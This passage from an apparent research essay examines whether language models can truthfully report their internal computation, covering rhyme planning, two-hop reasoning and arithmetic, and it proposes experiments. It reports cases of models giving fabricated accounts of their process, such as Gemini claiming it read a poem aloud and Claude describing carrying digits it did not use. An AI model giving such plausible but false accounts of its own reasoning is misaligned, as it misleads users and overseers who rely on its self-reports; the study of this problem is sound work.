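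They found little backward planning in the couplets. They took lines that a model had written under steering, removed the last word, and had the model complete them while still steering it. It was no more likely to produce the new rhyme than when they gave it the original, unsteered line, so the words in the steered line had apparently not made the new rhyme easier to reach. Tracing the features suggested that this was because the larger models started the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal the approaching line break made the models attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound they had to match.

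The same models did plan over shorter distances. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the word after that will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always produced "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing them made the correct article less likely. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model also had an active feature for a particular rhyme word shortly before it was due, such as "night" before "in the night".

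The two studies disagree partly because they use different tests. Maar and colleagues test whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen test whether, when the model is already being pushed towards a new rhyme, a steered line suits that rhyme better than an unsteered one. A model that prepares only slightly could pass the first test and fail the second. Together, the results suggest that small and medium-sized open models prepare their rhymes to some extent, but often only a few words ahead.

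#### Where the rhyme information is, and where the model uses it

Even when a rhyme is readable at the line break, the model may be using a copy stored elsewhere. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word. In every Gemma-3 model and the largest models of the other two families, a probe at the newline clearly outperformed one at the first word of the next line, so these models have information about the rhyme at the line break.

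The researchers then used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line with "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results for four of the models when the researchers replaced the activations at every layer.

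| Model | Copied at the last word of line one | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the copy at the newline. The figure for the other 13 models was between 0 and 7%, even for those where a probe could read the rhyme at the newline. These models kept using the rhyme word in the first line instead. In Gemma-3-27B, a few attention heads move the information from the rhyme word to the newline around layer 30 of 62. Copying the output of just five heads recovered about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole activation at the best layer. These results come from five pairs of lines with 20 completions each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

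Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the newline worked well in Gemma-3-27B, and also in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than either Gemma model.

The smallest models may not have a plan at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the rabbit experiment on open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the newline made Gemma 2 2B begin its line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, but did not redirect the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out." Jacopin also replaced the newline's activations with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin treats this as a limit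 on where the Claude result applies and does not claim to refute it.

The truthful answer at the line break therefore depends on the model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it could be "rabbit". A Qwen-3 model would often have to answer that it hasn't picked a word and only has a sound to match. If it says "rabbit" anyway, it may correctly predict how the line will end, but it isn't reporting a decision. If a probe finds "rabbit" at the newline but the model never uses that representation, a report of "rabbit" matches the probe but still doesn't describe what produces the rhyme.

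### A model describes how it wrote a poem

People usually ask a model about its writing much more loosely. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and, in the same prompt, for a description of its creative process. The model wrote six lines in rhyming couplets and then listed six steps: brainstorming, imagery, sound, theme, structure and rhyme, and revision. According to this description, it had jotted down phrases, pictured elephants on the savanna, chosen a simple rhyme scheme, and finally "read the poem aloud several times" and adjusted the wording until it felt right.

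The last step can't have happened, because the model cannot read anything aloud before answering. It also had no hidden draft to revise, since this version of Gemini did not write out a chain of thought first. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the six steps are "most likely a complete fabrication", modelled on human writers' accounts of their work.

They doubt that the model thinks about the characteristics of elephants or chooses a rhyme scheme in any sense close to the human one. On a more charitable reading, the first might correspond to activations that represent those characteristics, and the second to the rhyme in the first two lines making similar rhymes more likely later. But they see no sign that such processes caused the description.

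The rabbit couplet gives some support to the charitable reading. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more than one candidate ending active before it began the line, and it wrote towards one of them. The first step could arguably be called brainstorming, and the second working with structure and rhyme. So it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole description on the grounds that a language model couldn't do anything of the kind.

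But this makes only part of the description plausible. Claude's circuits can't show how Gemini wrote its poem, and even if Gemini worked in a similar way, its description might have come from human accounts. The details of the answer don't help much either. The phrases that Gemini says it jotted down include "gentle giants", "wrinkled hide" and "ancient wisdom", all of which appear in the poem, so any reader could have listed them. Gemini also names a rhyme scheme but no end word that it chose in advance, which is what the circuit evidence would lead us to look for.

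Comșa and Shanahan's claim that the process described is unlike anything a model does is therefore too strong for some of the steps. But their claim that nothing connects the description to the process is still the better explanation of this answer, especially since the answer mentions reading aloud. The answer to a narrower question, such as which rhyme word the model had planned, would be easier to check because a single word either matches the plan or doesn't.

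### Why a correct prediction isn't enough

Suppose a user gives a model the line about the carrot, stops it at the line break and asks which word it intends to end the next line with. The model answers "rabbit", and when the user lets it continue, the line ends in "rabbit". The answer and the line could easily match without a successful self-report.

First, the question may have created the plan. A model that normally waits until the end of the line to look for a rhyme can look for one early when asked. It will probably arrive at the same word, because "grab it" and the carrot suggest "rabbit" either way. The answer then correctly predicts the line without describing anything that existed before the question. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) raises the same problem about earlier experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour. A model can compute the response it would give and then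 extract the detail it was asked about.

Second, the answer may determine the line. Once a model that has learned to be consistent tells the user the line will end on "rabbit", it will usually end the line that way, even if it had not planned that word before it was asked.

Researchers can easily solve the second problem by asking one copy of the model for the word and having another copy write the line. The first problem is harder to solve. Comparing the model's answers with another model's guesses helps a little, since a good guess from the other model shows that the rhyme can be predicted from the first line. The carrot line would be a poor choice because its rhyme is easy to guess and because the couplet is now famous enough that newer models may have read about it. But even if the model predicts its own endings better than the other model does, it may only be better at imitating its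 own habits. Researchers have to change the plan to find out whether a report depends on it.

### A design for a decisive test

No published experiment seems to have done this with a rhyme. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a related task in which a model predicts the first, second or third word of its own answer to a question. A correct prediction doesn't show whether the model had already chosen the word or worked it out when asked. The sport experiment in the Jacobian lens study comes closer, because the model's answer changed with the swap from soccer to rugby. But the model's only task was to name the sport. A planned rhyme also affects the line of verse the model writes, so researchers can check separately whether they have changed the plan and whether the report has changed with it.

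The test below is a design that has not been run. It uses the carrot couplet because readers already know it, but a real experiment would need many new first lines.

1. Give the model the first line and stop at the newline. Every later step starts from a copy of this state.
2. Let some copies write the second line, say 100 times, and record the end words.
3. Ask other copies which word they had in mind for the end of the second line. These copies never write the line.
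4. Ask a different model to guess the end word from the first line.
5. Go back to fresh copies. At the newline only, suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and add "green". Then stop interfering and repeat steps 2 and 3.

The question in step 3 comes after the newline, so it can't change the state there. The copies that answer the question and the copies that write the line therefore start from the same plan, if there is one.

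The steered copies should first write lines that end in "green", which would show that the intervention worked. Otherwise, we can't learn anything about the plan from their reports. If the intervention worked, the reports are informative because nothing in the visible text suggests "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". A model that works out the ending from "grab it" when asked should still answer "rabbit", and so should the outside model.

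Adding "green" to the activations might also simply make the model likely to say "green" when asked for a word. This effect can be strong. In Jacopin's experiment, the model nearly always produced the injected word at the next opportunity, and the rhyme stayed the same. To distinguish this effect from a report of the planned rhyme, researchers could add a second steered condition. Lindsey and colleagues found that "green" changed the line's ending only when they added it at the newline, so the second condition could add it at an earlier token, where it doesn't change the ending. The predicted answers are as follows.

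| How the model produces its answer | No steering | "Green" at the newline | "Green" at an earlier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the plan | "rabbit" | "green" | "rabbit" |
| Works out a rhyme afresh | "rabbit" | "rabbit" | "rabbit" |
| Names any concept that is strongly active | "rabbit" | "green" | "green" |

Only the first row follows the plan in all three conditions. Real data would be messier, since a model can have several candidates active at once and doesn't always choose the same one, so it would make sense to compare rates. Suppose steering at the newline raises the share of lines ending in "green" from 0 to 70%. If it also raises the share of reports naming "green" from 0 to 65%, and steering at the earlier token leaves that share near 0, the reports depend on something close to the plan. If steering at the newline raises the share of reports only to 2%, the model is almost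 always getting its answer from somewhere else.

Researchers could also ask questions whose answer isn't the planted word, as in Lindsey's work on introspection. For example, they could ask whether the planned ending names an animal. The correct answer is yes for "rabbit" and no for "green".

The best evidence for word-level plans comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only Anthropic can run the experiment on it. Among open models, Gemma-3-27B looks like the best candidate because it uses the rhyme information at the newline. Researchers could take a line ending in "fright", replace its newline activations with those from the matching line ending in "fear", and ask the model for the end word it plans to use. The answer should rhyme with "fear" if the model reads its plan, and with "fright" if it works out a new rhyme from the visible line. The rhyme information reaches the newline about halfway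 through the network, so many layers remain to turn it into an answer.

The same test would be much harder to interpret in Llama-3.1-70B and the Qwen3 models, because their rhymes change only when researchers alter the activations at the rhyme word itself. A model that works out a rhyme afresh also uses the activations at that position, so finding "fear" there would lead it to the same report as a model that reads an existing plan.

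## Asking about the middle step when two facts are combined

Several words could end a line of verse, so nobody can say in advance which one a model should report. Questions that combine two facts are easier to check. For example, the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, and the only sensible middle step is Texas. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Texas the bridge entity, because it links the first fact (Dallas is in Texas) to the second (the capital of Texas is Austin). But the model can also easily re-derive the bridge when someone asks about it.

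### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". They traced the answer with the method they used for the rabbit couplet and found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital city. Together, the Texas features and the capital-naming features activate features for saying "Austin".

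They then suppressed each group of features in Claude itself. Without the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named the capitals of other states, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. Without the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. So the model keeps the two parts of the question partly separate and combines them late.

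If Texas is a step on the way to the answer, replacing it should change the answer. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit that usually handles states.

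The model also has a shortcut, in which Dallas promotes Austin without going through Texas. This isn't surprising, since the two cities appear together in many texts. Both routes run at the same time and favour the same answer. In the California experiment, the researchers pushed California hard enough to override whatever the shortcut was adding, so we can't tell from the result how much each route contributed originally. "Did you go through Texas?" may therefore have no simple yes-or-no answer, even for someone who can see the whole circuit.

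### How far models get without writing the middle step

Early results were mixed. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". According to *Reading Between the Dots* by Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), Yang and colleagues found that models identified the singer internally, but found weaker evidence that the models then used the singer to find the mother. Balesni and colleagues warned that memorised answers and shortcuts explained many apparent successes. Models did much worse at combining made-up facts that they had learned in fine-tuning (further training on new data).

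Greenblatt later tested newer models on combinations of facts that are unlikely to appear in any text, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4, from 2023, got about 10% of the two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60%. Gemini also got 34% of the three-hop questions right, but every model was at or near chance on four hops. Two-hop reasoning was therefore already well beyond what the early studies had found, and current models probably do better.

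Gemini's scores depend on filler in the prompt. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer, and without them Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. The numbers are unrelated to the question, but each one gives the model another position at which to run its layers, and later positions can use what it computed there.

Brauer and colleagues studied what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute while processing filler such as rows of dots. One task asked for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, and adding dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Another asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon. On this task, the logit lens showed the first number early in the dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the sum wrong, the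 readouts usually still contained both numbers but not the sum, which means the model had recalled both facts but failed to combine them.

The researchers also tested whether the model's answer depends on information stored at the dots. In a task that adds a given number to one recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death, they copied the cached keys and values at the dots from one question into another. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. This suggests that the model uses information stored at the dots, but that this information is usually not enough to determine the answer.

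#### Why it matters where the facts come from

A model can retrieve each fact separately and still fail to combine them, because its layers run in order. Suppose it retrieves state capitals mainly in the middle layers. If it works out "Texas" only after those layers, it's too late to look up the capital in the same pass. Biran and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this. As Brauer and colleagues summarise the result, models worked out the middle step in early layers and the second fact in later ones. Copying a late activation back into an earlier layer, which gives the model another chance to use the middle step, corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers.

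*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes failures in a model trained on two-hop questions to a similar mismatch. The model had strong evidence for the bridge by layer 5, and work on the second fact began after that. If a learned fact is available only before the bridge is ready, having learned it doesn't help. This may be why facts from fine-tuning are so hard to combine. Natural facts appear in many contexts during a model's original training, and some of these may teach the model to use them at several depths, whereas fine-tuning often presents a made-up fact in only one kind of sentence. Natural facts also offer more shortcuts, so some of their advantage doesn't come from two-step reasoning.

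Putting the facts in the prompt avoids the storage problem, since attention can fetch them from the text at many layers, but the model still has to learn to make two fetches in a row. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with seven short sentences: three giving people's birth years, three saying that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. No model reliably beat the 33% accuracy of guessing among the three years, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The largest standard transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

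Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a related test. Greenblatt put a lookup table for each hop into the prompt and repeated the tables and the question several times, and the model answered every two- and three-hop question correctly. Repetition probably helps because the model can attend only to earlier text. When it processes the first copy of a table, it may not yet have worked out which row it needs, but by the second copy it has. The two results don't conflict, since Opus is a much more capable model and its prompt repeated the facts more often.

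### Evidence that the middle step drives the answer

The Dallas experiment used one prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides broader evidence from swaps on 50 two-hop questions, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category as the bridge. The swaps redirected the answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

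The vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case swapping spider for ant would simply insert the new answer. To test this, the researchers compared bridge swaps with direct swaps of the answers at different depths. The bridge swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as we'd expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

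The researchers also built bridge representations without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that hint at the same bridge in different ways. Across 90 questions, swapping only the J-space part of these representations redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which held most of the variance, did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when they kept the bridge's J-space coordinates fixed. So the part of the bridge that the model uses to reach its answer is largely the part it can put into words, which makes a truthful report possible but not necessarily likely.

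When the swap failed, the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens vector may have been a poor match for the model's representation of the bridge. In the related test with countries and number words, most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap. The 30% failure rate on Sonnet and Opus is therefore not an estimate of how often these models use shortcuts.

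*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that take images as well as text. The model sees a flag, say Canada's, and has to name the region that contains the country's capital, so it must go from Canada to Ottawa to Ontario. Across 40 questions of this general kind, changing only the model's representation of the country could redirect the final answer, for example to Attica, the region around Athens. Changing the representation of the capital as well gave better control, so a change to an early step seems to carry through only partly to later ones.

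#### Two middle steps in order

Arithmetic makes it possible to follow more than one hidden step. Opus 4.5 worked through "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" by going through 21, 42 and 49 in order. None of the three numbers appeared in the J-space during roughly the first third of the network. They then rose together, with no clear order until 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way up. The number 42 reached the top about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 did so only in the last layers.

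The researchers also replaced activations at different depths and found that each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown it. This is stronger evidence than the readout alone, which could in principle list numbers the model never uses. A report of "I added, then doubled, then added 7" would match this computation, but a model could also produce that report just by reading the prompt, because the steps have to happen in that order.

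### When the answer appears before the bridge

Other models don't always show such a neat sequence. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two to four hops in GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a separate prompt and has the model describe what it contains. For questions the model answered correctly, they recorded the first layer at which each entity could be decoded. These are the averages for Llama 3, which has 32 layers.

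| Hops in the question | First bridge, at the subject's last token | Final answer, at the question's last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| 3 | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| 4 | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

In four-hop questions, the final answer could be decoded before the first step towards it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many things connected with the question at once, including likely answers, and that deeper layers select among them. If this is right, a report that lists the steps in order could describe a process that didn't take place, even if every entity it names was active.

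One reason for caution about this result is that Liu and colleagues saw no inversion in two-hop questions, the kind used in most of the swap experiments. They also note that Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy and can match an entity by accident, although the four-hop pattern remained after filtering. More importantly, being able to decode an answer at layer 4 doesn't mean that the model uses it there. In the Claude experiments, changing the bridge changed the answer to match, which is stronger evidence about the order of the computation, but those experiments cover different models and mostly shorter chains.

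### What "I went through Texas" shows

Suppose a model answers "Austin" and the user asks how it got there. There are four cases, depending on whether the model used Texas as the middle step and whether its explanation includes that step.

| | The model names Texas | The model doesn't name Texas |
|---|---|---|
| It used Texas | The report is true, but may not come from the earlier step | The report leaves out a real step |
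| It used only the shortcut | Every fact in the report is true, but the account of the method is false | "I just knew it" would be a true report |

The user sees only whether the model names Texas, and wants to know whether it used Texas to reach its answer. The report helps only if the model names Texas more often when it has used it than when it hasn't. Re-derivation could remove that difference, because working out which state contains Dallas takes only one step and so is easier than the original question.

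A model's report may be very weak evidence of how it computed the answer, even if it almost always names the right state. Suppose we think there's a 70% chance that the model used Texas. If it names Texas 99% of the time when it used that step and 98% of the time when it took the shortcut, then hearing "Texas" raises our estimate only to about 70.2%.

#### A study that sorted real explanations

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) came close to filling in this table. The researchers asked Gemma 2 and Mistral models two-hop questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from, and then asked for a simple explanation of the answer. They used another model to extract the bridge from the explanation, and Patchscopes to look for the same bridge in activations from the original question. These are the results for correct answers.

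| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right bridge detected and named | 40% | 54% | 62% |
| Right bridge detected, but not named | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Right bridge named, but not detected | 18% | 20% | 15% |
| Right bridge neither detected nor named | 28% | 15% | 13% |
| A different bridge named and detected | 8% | 7% | 6% |

With the last row excluded, the 27B model named the right bridge in about 95% of the cases where Patchscopes found it and about 54% of those where it didn't. This difference doesn't show that the explanations draw on the hidden step. A model that has learned well who directed *Persona* is more likely both to activate "Ingmar Bergman" during the question and to recall him when asked to explain, so the same difference would appear even if no explanation drew on the earlier activation.

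The study's categories also go beyond what detection can show. Bhan and colleagues treat a bridge that is neither detected nor named as evidence of a shortcut, and call a model that names an undetected bridge an "explainer parrot". For the 27B model, however, they searched seven layers at one token, and the bridge could have been elsewhere. A bridge they did detect may also have played no part in the answer. The rows therefore separate detected from undetected bridges, which is only a rough proxy for whether the model used them.

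When the 27B model answered incorrectly, its explanation still named the right bridge 56% of the time. In many of these cases Patchscopes also detected the bridge, so the model may have completed the first step and failed at the second. In others, the model may have recalled the bridge only when it wrote the explanation.

#### Naming the bridge before answering

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) sorted cases in a similar way in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, but had the model write the bridge before the answer. In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the written reasoning in 32 to 54% of cases named a bridge that their probe had not detected. They suggest that the models reached those answers through a shortcut.

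That conclusion doesn't follow from the probe result. A model that writes "Justin Bieber" as Hailey Bieber's spouse must have computed the name somewhere, even if a probe at one layer and two positions misses it. Once it has written the name, the model can also use it to find the answer. When Hong and colleagues replaced the hidden state for the bridge with one for another bridge, the output changed in about 61% of cases. We can therefore use these figures to study written reasoning and the limits of probes, but not to judge whether a later report is true.

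### Controls that could separate the cases

The obvious control is to swap the bridge while the model answers, stop interfering, and then ask which bridge it used. The Dallas question is a poor choice for this. After a swap from Texas to California, the model would answer "Sacramento", and it could then report "California" either because of the swap or because it inferred the state from its earlier answer.

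A better test would use a question where two possible middle steps lead to the same answer. This test is a proposal, not a published experiment. Lake Titicaca lies on the border between Peru and Bolivia, and Spanish is an official language of both. Researchers could ask which official language colonisation brought to the country where the lake lies. "Spanish" is the natural answer whether the middle step is Peru or Bolivia.

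1. Ask the question and use the lens to see which country is active. Suppose it's Peru.
2. In a fresh copy, swap Peru for Bolivia while the model answers. It should still say "Spanish", so the visible text is the same in both copies.
3. Stop interfering, keep the stored activations, and ask each copy which country it had in mind.
4. Make the same swap in a question about the country's currency. The answer should change from the sol to the boliviano, which confirms that the swap reaches the computation.

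A model that reads its earlier state should answer "Peru" in the first copy and "Bolivia" in the second. A model that re-derives the answer, infers it from the text or relies on general knowledge has the same conversation to work from in both copies, so it should give each answer at the same rate in both. Either answer is also reasonable for the lake, whereas with Dallas, a model might detect California in its stored activations and then reject it because it knows Dallas is in Texas.

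The two extra checks from the rhyme test would apply here too. Researchers could add Bolivia at a point where it doesn't affect the currency answer, and they could ask whether the country has a coastline, which Peru has and Bolivia doesn't.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a further check on specificity. Its questions rely on facts in the prompt about made-up entities, so the model can't have memorised the answer. For each hop, the researchers prepare a version of the prompt in which one changed fact leads to a different entity. They take the activations from the point where the model writes that entity and copy them into the original run. As a control, they copy in activations for an entity from an unrelated question. If both changes disturb the answer in the same way, the model may just be reacting to interference. The researchers test steps that the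 model writes down, but the same control would work for swapping a hidden bridge entity.

#### Wrong answers caused by a wrong bridge

Wrong answers can be used to test whether a report is based on the model's earlier state, without planting a state. If a model answered wrongly because it used the wrong bridge, a report based on the earlier state should name that bridge, while a fresh derivation might give the right one. In the NeuroFaith study, the explanation named an incorrect bridge that Patchscopes also detected for 14 to 17% of the Gemma models' wrong answers and 8% of Mistral's.

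These are the most interesting cases in the study, but they don't settle whether the model is reporting the step it used. A model that has the wrong director for *Persona* will repeat the mistake when asked to explain. It might also invent a bridge to fit its wrong answer. The study doesn't isolate the useful cases, where the model names the right bridge when asked about it alone but uses a different one in the two-hop question, and its answer there fits several bridges.

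The paper includes a practical test of how useful the explanations are. The researchers supplied the correct bridge in the prompt and asked again. This should help more when the explanation pointed to a failure at the first step than at the second, and the difference should be larger for explanations that match the activations. Across this and related tests, the paper's measure did better than two older ways of judging explanations in six of nine settings.

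#### What the existing experiments leave open

In the closest experiment on Claude, researchers swapped a passage's language in the J-space, which changed both Claude's report of the language and the answers that depended on the language. However, they tested the report and the answers in separate prompts, so Claude never had to say which language it had used for an answer it had already given.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) used multiple-choice questions containing a hint to study models trained to explain their own behaviour. The researchers changed the model's activations over the question and measured the effect on its answer and, in a separate run, on its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so the answer and the explanation clearly share much of their computation. But the explanation prompt contains the question, so a model that worked through the question again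 with the same circuits would also produce this correlation.

None of these studies swaps the hidden middle step, leaves the answer unchanged, and then asks the model about that step in the same conversation. Until one does, "I went through Texas" is good evidence that the model knows where Dallas is, but we have to examine the circuit to tell whether it used that knowledge to reach "Austin".

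## Explanations that describe a method the model did not use

A model that says it reached its answer by first identifying Texas names a step it may have taken. But researchers have found that one model's clear explanation of how it did simple arithmetic didn't match the method they traced inside it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The model runs two paths in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit, rather than adding the ones, carrying, and then adding the tens.

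The path for size uses rough features. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have.

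The first path allows 91, 92 or 95, and the second allows 85, 95 or 105, so only 95 fits both.

The researchers also found the feature for "6 plus 9" active outside arithmetic problems, when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, so the model uses this feature to set the last digit.

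The researchers then asked the model for 36 + 59 in a conversation, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. They traced how the model produced this "95" too and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the school method.

The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the traced circuit contains no carrying, and the tens digit comes from the rough estimate. The explanation describes a valid way to add the numbers, and its calculations are correct, but it is not an accurate account of what the model did.

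This is only one exchange, and the tracing method misses much of the computation, so we can't completely rule out that the model carried a digit somewhere else. The question is also ambiguous. People often ask "how did you get that?" because they want a reason to believe the answer, and the school method provides a good one. The model may have been giving that reason, when the researchers wanted to know how it had computed the answer.

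Llama-3.1-8B, like Claude, adds by running several computations in parallel. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit of just 28 neurons in one layer of the model that handles sums of plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Each of the circuit's computations is ambiguous on its own. A truthful explanation of how either model adds would therefore be nothing like the method taught in textbooks.

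### Why training separates doing from explaining

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills in different ways. When the training text contains "36+59=95", training adjusts the model's weights to make "95" more likely after the equals sign. The method doesn't matter, so the model can use any mixture of estimates and memorised digits that produces the right number.

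The model learns to explain sums from text in which people explain sums, and people write about carrying. This training makes the model's explanations more like theirs, but never compares them with the circuit that did the addition. A model can therefore become excellent at both adding and explaining addition without any connection between the two. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the same account more tentatively, saying that the mismatch "may reflect" this way of learning.

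Later training on people's ratings probably doesn't make these explanations much more accurate, because the raters also see only the text. Most would prefer the familiar explanation to one about a sum "near 92".

### Teaching a model a task and asking for the rule

The model could explain addition by copying people because so many people have explained it. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, looked at what happens when a model learns a task for which it may have no such explanation to copy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to do four tasks without writing any steps:

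- Sorting: put four to eight numbers in increasing order.
- Table lookup: convert two Greek letters to numbers using one table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find the color for the result in a second table. The instructions never mention the subtraction.
- Hot Square Capture: play an invented game on a 4×4 board, where a piece can capture only when it moves from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a checkerboard pattern.
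- Chess: give the first move of the solution to a puzzle.

After each answer, the researchers asked the model to justify it. For every task except chess, they also asked it for the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the correct rules, graded the replies.

Accuracy rose on all four tasks during training, but the explanations for the board game and chess didn't improve. The models made up rules for the board game, such as one about the square between two pieces being hot. On chess, gpt-oss-20b wrote less and less sensibly about the game, while Llama gave partly readable but invented reasons and called pieces by the names of their squares.

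Both models did better on sorting, where they could usually justify their answers and state the rule. They sometimes claimed to sort by text length and then alphabetically. But they had the sorted list available when they justified it, and increasing order is an obvious rule to guess.

In a variant of the lookup task, the models had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. They stated the correct rule a substantial fraction of the time, but they had guessed it about as often before any training, so their correct answers are not good evidence of self-report. Ryd and colleagues conclude overall that the models could not give the correct reason for what they did, with sorting as a doubtful exception.

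The subtraction task is the best designed of the four. The researchers generated new tables for every example, so the model couldn't memorise the answers and almost certainly had to compute the difference. The board game is weaker evidence because it has only 480 positions, and 86% of them are draws with best play. A model could learn good moves for many of these without representing the capture rule, in which case it would have no rule to report.

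#### Objections to the experiment

Ryd and colleagues note that the models learned the tasks very narrowly. A model trained to sort lists was noticeably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted list. Someone who can do a task in only one setting may not have the kind of knowledge that can be explained. They also acknowledge that the tasks were simple and that training damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, so a bad explanation of a move doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked access to its reasons.

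A commenter objected that results from two small models not trained to reason are weak evidence about other models. The reply was that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and was only half a year old, and the commenter withdrew that part of the objection. Both models are, however, far smaller than the leading ones. Another commenter suggested that fine-tuning can teach a rule either as a trait of the character the model plays in conversation or as a pattern-matching habit that the character would know nothing about.

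Letting the models reason in writing didn't solve the problem either. A further experiment rewarded both models for good moves in the board game and let them write whatever they liked before moving. Both learned to play but not to state the correct rules. Llama gave wrong ones, and gpt-oss-20b kept responding that it didn't know them.

#### When accurate reports appear later in training

More training can change the result. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had hidden preferences made up of five numbers, such as the weight given to a washing machine's noise or price. The models saw only choices during training. The researchers then asked the models for the numbers in a separate conversation and compared their reports with the weights implied by their own choices.

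At an early checkpoint, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the weights implied by its choices and the intended weights. But its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By a later checkpoint, the correlation for its choices had risen to 0.92 and the correlation for its reports to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never matched their choices as closely. Ryd and colleagues might have seen better explanations if they had used a larger model and trained it for longer, at least for preferences this simple.

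The improvement seems to depend on where the model stores what it has learned. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the later checkpoint relied on layers five or six places earlier than the first checkpoint did. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, which forced it to store the preferences early. The model reported its preferences much more accurately this way than when they trained all its layers.

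In a further comparison of 32 pairs of models, those that reported accurately depended most on layer 38 for both choosing and reporting. Those that reported inaccurately also depended most on layer 38 for reporting, but on layer 49 for choosing. This fits the earlier point that results formed late in the network are harder to report.

### The same problem in people

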